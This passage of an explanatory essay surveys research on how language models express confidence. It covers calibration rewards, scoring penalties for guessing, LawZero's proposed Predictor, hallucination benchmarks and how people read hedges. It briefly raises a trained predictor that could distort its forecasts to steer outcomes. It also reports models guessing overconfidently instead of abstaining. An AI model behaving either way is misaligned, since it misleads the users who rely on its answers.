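In the original model, the activations at the confidence number pointed to a high number whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the activations for wrong answers often pointed to a low number. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had some information about its errors and that training improved how it expressed that information. This agrees with the earlier finding that probes can detect errors better than a model's stated confidence does.

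They also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain, so that other software could step in before the model settled on an answer. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, writing it pays when

3.5c > 5c − 2(1 − c)

which means that c is below 57%. The marker therefore amounts to a forecast that the answer has less than a 57% chance of being right, and a developer who wanted more or fewer warnings could change the points.

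Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this may not reflect better reasoning. The original model ended with a proper answer line only 58.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the trained model. If responses without an answer line counted as wrong, the original model was right about 30% of the time when it included one, so formatting could explain the entire gain.

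Later methods change what the model's confidence is trained to match. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the model answers each question several times, and the reward depends on how close each stated confidence is to the share of those answers that were right. The reward can therefore use absolute error, which would encourage exaggerated confidence if the target were whether a single answer was right. If seven of ten answers are right, a confidence of 0.7 has an error of zero. But 0.7 also gets the highest reward when the model states it for one of the three wrong answers, so the model learns how hard the question is without learning to recognize which of its answers are wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer, and uses both in training.

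None of these rewards guarantees calibration after training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, limited data, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar questions can still worsen calibration, so developers have to test it on new questions.

### Teaching confidence by example

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of the confidence it should state. Cacioli preregistered a test of this on Gemma 3 4B, which had stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and Cacioli set a target confidence based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

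The preregistered plan excluded questions on which the most common answer was wrong, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, 963 of which had a target of 95%, and the model learned to state 95% almost regardless of the question. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules Cacioli had set in advance, this was a negative result.

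Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, a change that was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A model trained with the targets shuffled between questions scored only 0.501, so the improvement didn't come merely from practice with the format. The model had learned just two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

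These levels are useful for deciding which answers to check, but both are about 17 or 18 percentage points off. Accuracy was again lower than before training, at 49.7%. The wrong answers in the training examples probably didn't cause this, since accuracy had fallen by as much when the examples contained only right ones. Little of the skill transferred to multiple-choice questions from other subjects, where the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

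Cacioli describes the method as teaching a model to express its self-consistency, meaning how well its repeated answers agree. But the training targets are based on how many of those answers are correct, which requires an answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its self-consistency is 100% but its target is 5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model can learn to state useful confidence from the agreement of its answers alone.

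### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to use such training while popular benchmarks reward guessing. If "I don't know" earns the same score as a wrong answer, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

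The results of two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA illustrate the problem. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy didn't reflect less knowledge, because when both models were prompted to always make their best guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

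Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how the grader will score the answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. A model with a chance c of being right expects to earn

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive exactly when c is above t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. A model could then guess freely when errors are cheap, for example in a quiz about acronyms, and hold back when they are dangerous, as with the load limit of an elevator.

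They tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models, comparing ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing errors. In that method, the model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it replied "I don't know". The table gives average scores, with the result of the consistency check after each arrow:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
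|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy score, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When a point was deducted for each error, the check raised every score, whether or not the question included the penalty. The penalty therefore gives developers an incentive to reduce errors even when it is unstated. Stating the penalty also raised all four models' scores without the check, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

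Kalai and colleagues also found that the check improved scores when the question stated that errors carried no penalty. Abstaining was pointless in that case, so they changed the method to have the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right when the rule called for at least 75% confidence, and fewer than 90% when it called for at least 90%. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The models may also have estimated their own accuracy reasonably but failed to apply the rule to that estimate, since they generally abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Asking them to state their confidence as well would help to separate the two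 explanations.

This was a test of scoring and prompting, and the researchers didn't train any models on the new scores. But the proposal is closely related to RLCR. Suppose a model with confidence q faces the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1 and answers whenever q is above t. Score it with the equivalent rule that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Its average over all the thresholds is

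½ × (1 + 2q − q²) if its answer is right, and ½ × (1 − q²) if it is wrong

This is the RLCR reward apart from the constants, so training on questions with randomly chosen thresholds would reward the same accurate self-assessment as RLCR. The model would show its confidence by answering or declining to answer, instead of by writing a number.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Their scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I'd guess Saturn, but check".

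### Training models to sample and to update

Models can also be trained to sample from a stated distribution. Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights to draw a single random number from 24 families of distributions. They compared training with log loss on numbers drawn from the right distribution with a second method, which calculated the correct probability of every next token and trained the model to match it. For example, if a whole number is drawn uniformly from 1 to 12 and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 4/12, because four of the numbers begin with 1. After a 1, the number should end with probability 1/4, or continue with 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each.

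Both methods made the models much better at sampling, even from six families of distributions not seen in training. Some of the skill carried over to requests in ordinary language. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B originally chose Wednesday about 80% of the time, and training reduced this to roughly 40%, still far above one in seven. When Gemma 3 27B was asked for a random city, four cities originally made up 74% of its answers, and this fell to 15% or 24%, depending on the method. Training also made the models worse at school mathematics problems. A system that can use a random number generator instead would avoid this problem.

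To update its beliefs, a model has to work out what the evidence implies, so a known target distribution is not enough. "Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models", a 2025 paper by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, studied this with a flight-choice task. A simulated user with hidden preferences chose among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model had to predict each choice. An ideal predictor would start with a probability for each possible set of preferences and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every choice. Without extra training, the models improved much less from round to round than this ideal predictor.

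Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned models either on the user's actual choices or on the ideal predictor's guesses. Training on the guesses worked better, even though some were wrong. A plausible reason is that early in a conversation, the evidence is too thin to infer the user's choice, so training on that choice rewards lucky guesses. The ideal predictor's guesses, including the wrong ones, depend only on the evidence so far. The skill also transferred to hotel recommendations and online shopping, where the models had received no such training. This is evidence that training on a narrow task can teach a language model a general habit of updating on evidence. But all these tasks involve inferring a user's preferences from their choices, so the result doesn't establish that the model would also update well on evidence about a disease or an election.

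### LawZero's Predictor

The experiments above adjust models that learned from ordinary text. LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, proposes changing the training data from the start. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a model called the Predictor, which would receive a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and output the probability that it is true. This is an event probability, whereas an ordinary language model outputs token probabilities.

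*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computer programs would appear as facts, and nearly everything else as a report that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The Predictor would treat the truth of the claim as a hidden variable and estimate its probability from all the records.

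Suppose a claim X has a 30% chance of being true before anyone comments on it. A certain source would assert X with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The source therefore asserts X with probability

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

A next-token predictor trained on this source's writing learns the probability that the source asserts X, which is 0.25. The Predictor has to infer the probability that X is true given that the source asserted it, which is 0.18/0.25 = 0.72. A second, independent source of the same quality that also asserted X would raise this to 0.94, while one that copied the first would leave it at 0.72. A source that would assert X whether or not it was true would leave the probability at 0.30, however often it repeated the claim. Inferring whether a claim is true in this way would address the problem that log loss rewards a model for repeating a popular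 myth.

In this example, we know how reliable the source is, but the Predictor would have to infer both the reliability of its sources and the truth of their claims. Assertions alone can't settle both, because if we swapped "true" and "false" for every hidden variable and adjusted the other probabilities to match, the model would predict the same assertions. The Predictor therefore needs some facts it can check, and it has to generalize from them to subjects with few such facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that the truth of a claim will usually be the simplest explanation of what many sources say about it, and that the distinction between facts and reports will carry over to new subjects. They say experiments still have to confirm both assumptions.

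If the premises hold, the paper proves that with enough computation, the Predictor's probabilities converge to the Bayesian posterior for statements that someone could in principle observe. This posterior is the probability that follows from a starting belief and the data by Bayes' rule. It also becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be highly confident when the posterior is not. For things nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions, the paper argues less formally that the Predictor can still judge whether a probability lies in a given range. The posterior itself can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting belief is bad, so the theorem doesn't guarantee true answers.

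A separate theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It requires that training never reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, since such rewards could teach it to distort its predictions to bring about an outcome. Under this and other conditions, the probability is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible ones with the same training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It also doesn't cover misuse or harm from ordinary prediction errors.

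The Predictor could answer a question directly, or by averaging over possible explanations proposed by another model, the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be fast but "potentially incoherent", and they introduce averaging partly to improve coherence. Training would also penalize conflicts among the probabilities of the hidden statements. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so it would be more important to test whether separating facts from reports makes the probabilities more accurate on disputed claims.

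Nobody can run that test on a finished Predictor yet. The July 2026 paper specifies what the sorting of records must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start the Predictor from an existing language model, although they suggest fine-tuning one as an early experiment. Later in July, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In late November, LawZero's research page included theory and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions would cause harm.

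## Deployed assistants and the people who rely on them

LawZero's Predictor doesn't exist yet, so people have to rely on assistants that write an answer and leave the user to decide whether to believe it. How well that works depends on how often the assistant makes something up when it lacks the information, and on whether the user notices.

### What assistants do when they don't know

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess wrongly with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a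 wrong one. Another language model then marks each reply as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The main score gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for the rest:

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The benchmark also has a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator leaves out the correct answers, so a rate of 70% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 70% of the questions it failed to get right, and a partly correct answer or none to the other 30%. It doesn't mean that 70% of all the model's answers are false.

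A very knowledgeable model can have a high rate. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions. Per 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 672 |
| Incorrect | 238 |
| Partly correct | 24 |
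| Not attempted | 66 |

The hallucination rate is 238 / (24 + 238 + 66) = 72.6%, but only about a quarter of the answers the model gave were wrong (238 of 934). If the model had learned the answers to 50 of the 66 questions it skipped, and nothing else had changed, its hallucination rate would have risen to 238/278, or 86%. So the rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and can get worse as the model learns more.

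A model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong in most of its definite answers. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of the questions, and more than half of its definite answers were false. A user who wants to know how often an answer is wrong needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate.

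Artificial Analysis has since replaced the questions. Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops those that had become too easy, which leaves 3,000 according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 still had the highest accuracy. The other figures for the two models below follow from the published ones, so they are approximate:

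| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
| Score | 46 | 54 |
| Share of definite answers that were wrong | about 24% | about 7% |

Someone who can easily check answers might prefer Fable 5.1, which got more questions right than Carbon, but Carbon is probably better for someone who can't. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it wasn't in the top three on score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that a score of 0 would have placed it fourth of 36 at launch.

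Developers can evidently change this behavior quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. That score and its accuracy of about 53% imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. A year later, Carbon answered about 5% wrongly, on a harder set of questions.

The scores don't exactly measure how assistants behave in ordinary conversations. Most users don't tell the assistant to stay silent when unsure, so it may guess more, and many assistants can look things up. Answering also raises the expected score whenever the answer has a better than 50% chance of being right, but the prompt doesn't mention this threshold. A model that answered only when it was 90% sure would score lower for following the instruction too strictly.

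### What people think the model knows

Even an assistant that is wrong only 7% of the time is more useful if people can tell which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether they can. In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the answer's letter. For trivia, they used the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

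In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Answers from | Model's token probability | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance. The model contained information that could have helped them, but the explanation didn't convey it. They also couldn't make up for this with their own knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

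People's estimates were also poorly calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. This result is less convincing than the AUROC because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, well below what someone who used them for everyday questions might reasonably expect. Choosing questions this way puts people at a disadvantage without affecting the model's own calibration, but it doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

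A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Some were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident. The comparison between long and short explanations had a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the ratings were 25 times as probable if length had an effect as if it had none. But the extra text didn't help people spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

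These models date from 2022 to 2024, and current assistants may give better explanations, but the problem probably affects them too. A longer explanation of a false answer surrounds the false statement with more true ones, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't check any of them.

### Does "I'm not sure" help?

The same experiment varied whether the model's explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of its token probabilities. People's confidence closely followed this wording for all three models. To simulate an assistant that hedges when it should, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the token probability. In these ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used such an assistant. The hedges they saw were unrelated to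 the model's confidence, and they might have relied on them more or less after learning how well they worked.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to participants following fewer wrong answers, though participants still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

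This doesn't necessarily mean assistants should hedge more. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 50% of the time. The user accepts 90% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones, and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

| When the assistant hedges | User's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 68% |
| On every answer | 60% |
| Only on its wrong answers | 74% |

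An assistant that hedges every answer makes this user worse off, because it leads them to reject answers that were better than their own. Hedging helps if it appears mostly on wrong answers, so the assistant needs some signal of its own errors to hedge usefully.

Numbers can do harm as well. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people took part in an experiment in which some answered questions, saw a model's answer, and answered again. One group also saw the model's stated confidence:

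| What people saw | Accuracy, before → after | Own confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| The answer and its stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

Both groups became more accurate by similar amounts, but the people who saw the model's confidence also became much more confident. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 6 percentage points at the start and by almost 15 at the end. Seeing the model's overconfident estimates seems to have made them more overconfident.

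### How likely is "unlikely"?

Assistants express uncertainty more often in words than in numbers, and a word conveys it accurately only if the reader and the model associate it with roughly the same probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions describes, from "impossible" to "certain". It compared the average answers with human figures that two statisticians had compiled from 20 earlier studies.

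The models ranked the probability words in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50%. If an assistant describes a side effect as "possible", the patient learns very little about how likely it is.

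Models also gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. Across "likely" and "unlikely", the models' numbers were 5 or 6 percentage points higher on average. If an assistant uses "unlikely" for a 20% chance of side effects, a patient may understand 15%. The paper's abstract emphasizes that this bias affects negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence that it is larger for them is weak. The difference was about 2 points and only borderline significant when models gave a number alone, and it wasn't significant when they also explained their choice.

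Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate request what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15 and Mistral 7B by 27. Mistral 7B would have done slightly better by answering 50 every time, which would have put it off by 25. So the large models could put a good estimate into words without losing much accuracy, but the smallest could not.

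None of this tests whether the estimate is accurate. A model can use "unlikely" to mean what people mean by it and still apply it to things that happen half the time.

The meaning of an uncertainty expression can also depend on the statement it appears in. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem and colleagues asked 94 people to assign numbers to 14 expressions, using statements nobody could verify so that opinions about the facts wouldn't interfere. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary of the results, with other statements, models gave the same expression a higher number when they took the statement to be true than when they took it to be false. People do this too, but much less. An assistant summarizing a doctor's opinion could therefore make "probably" sound stronger or weaker depending on whether the model takes the diagnosis to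 be correct.

### Why fluency is not evidence

Suppose an assistant writes "She was born in Leeds on 12 March 1931 and trained as a nurse." Sentences of this form are common, so the model can give high probabilities to nearly all the tokens that make up the sentence's structure. If the woman's birthday was not in its training data, the uncertainty is confined to the few tokens of the date. The software samples a date and displays it like any other text, so a date with a probability of 0.01 looks the same to the reader as one with a probability of 0.99.

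Bayes' rule shows how much a confident tone could tell us. Say an assistant is right 70% of the time. If it uses a confident tone in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, a confident answer still has a 70% chance of being right. If it uses the tone in 95% of its right answers but only 80% of its wrong ones, the chance is

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) = 0.735

A hesitant answer from this second assistant has only a 37% chance of being right. An assistant that is confident by default can therefore give a useful warning when it hesitates, but its usual confident tone still gives almost no reassurance.

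A language model's tone often misleads people about how far to trust its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which leads people to over-rely on wrong answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which a coherent, confident style made people overestimate how reliable a model was. References had a similar effect, even when they were irrelevant or the model had made them up.

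### What a user can infer

A user who wants to know whether to believe an answer has four signals to choose from:

| Signal | When it is available | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Open models and some programming interfaces, but not usually chat apps | How likely this model was to write this token here | It changes with the wording, and reward training or prior reasoning can push it close to 1 for wrong answers |
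| Agreement across repeated answers | To anyone willing to ask several times | How consistently the model gives the same answer | The same error can recur every time |
| Stated percentage | To anyone who asks for it | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | It often stays near 90% whatever the question |
| Confident tone | Always | Mostly the assistant's usual style | It is much the same for right and wrong answers |

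Token probabilities are most useful to developers, who can test them on questions with known answers and set a cutoff for their own product. For someone with a single answer and no such test, a probability of 0.9 is hard to interpret, because it might belong to the word that answers the question, such as "Paris", or to a comma.

Agreement between repeated answers is the best of these signals for an ordinary user, as long as each request starts a new conversation. Otherwise the earlier answer is part of the context, and the model may repeat it. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model answers 70 correctly every time, guesses differently each time on 20, and has learned a popular myth about each of the other 10. A user who asks each question five times will find consistent answers to about 80 of them, of which 70, or 87.5%, are right. Asking fifty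 times won't raise that share, because the model repeats the myths every time.

Reward training can make a model's consistent answers less likely to be right. If the model now repeats the same wrong answer to each of 10 of the 20 questions on which its answers used to vary, it answers 90 questions consistently, and only 78% of those answers are right. Disagreement among its answers is a more reliable signal than agreement in this example, because the model hasn't learned the answer to any question on which its answers vary, either before or after the training.

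An assistant's stated confidence means little until someone has checked it against how often its answers are right. If a user checks 50 answers that an assistant marked as 90% certain and finds 35 of them right, then "90%" from that assistant means about 70% on questions of that kind, give or take 6 or 7 points. This correction may not hold for another subject, a different phrasing of the question, or the next version of the model. Without such a check, a low percentage deserves more attention than a high one, because assistants give high ones so often.

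All four signals come from the same model, so none of them can expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. To catch such a mistake, the user needs information from outside the model. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they barely supported the claim. A link helps a user who opens it and finds the date there, but otherwise it only makes the answer sound more confident.
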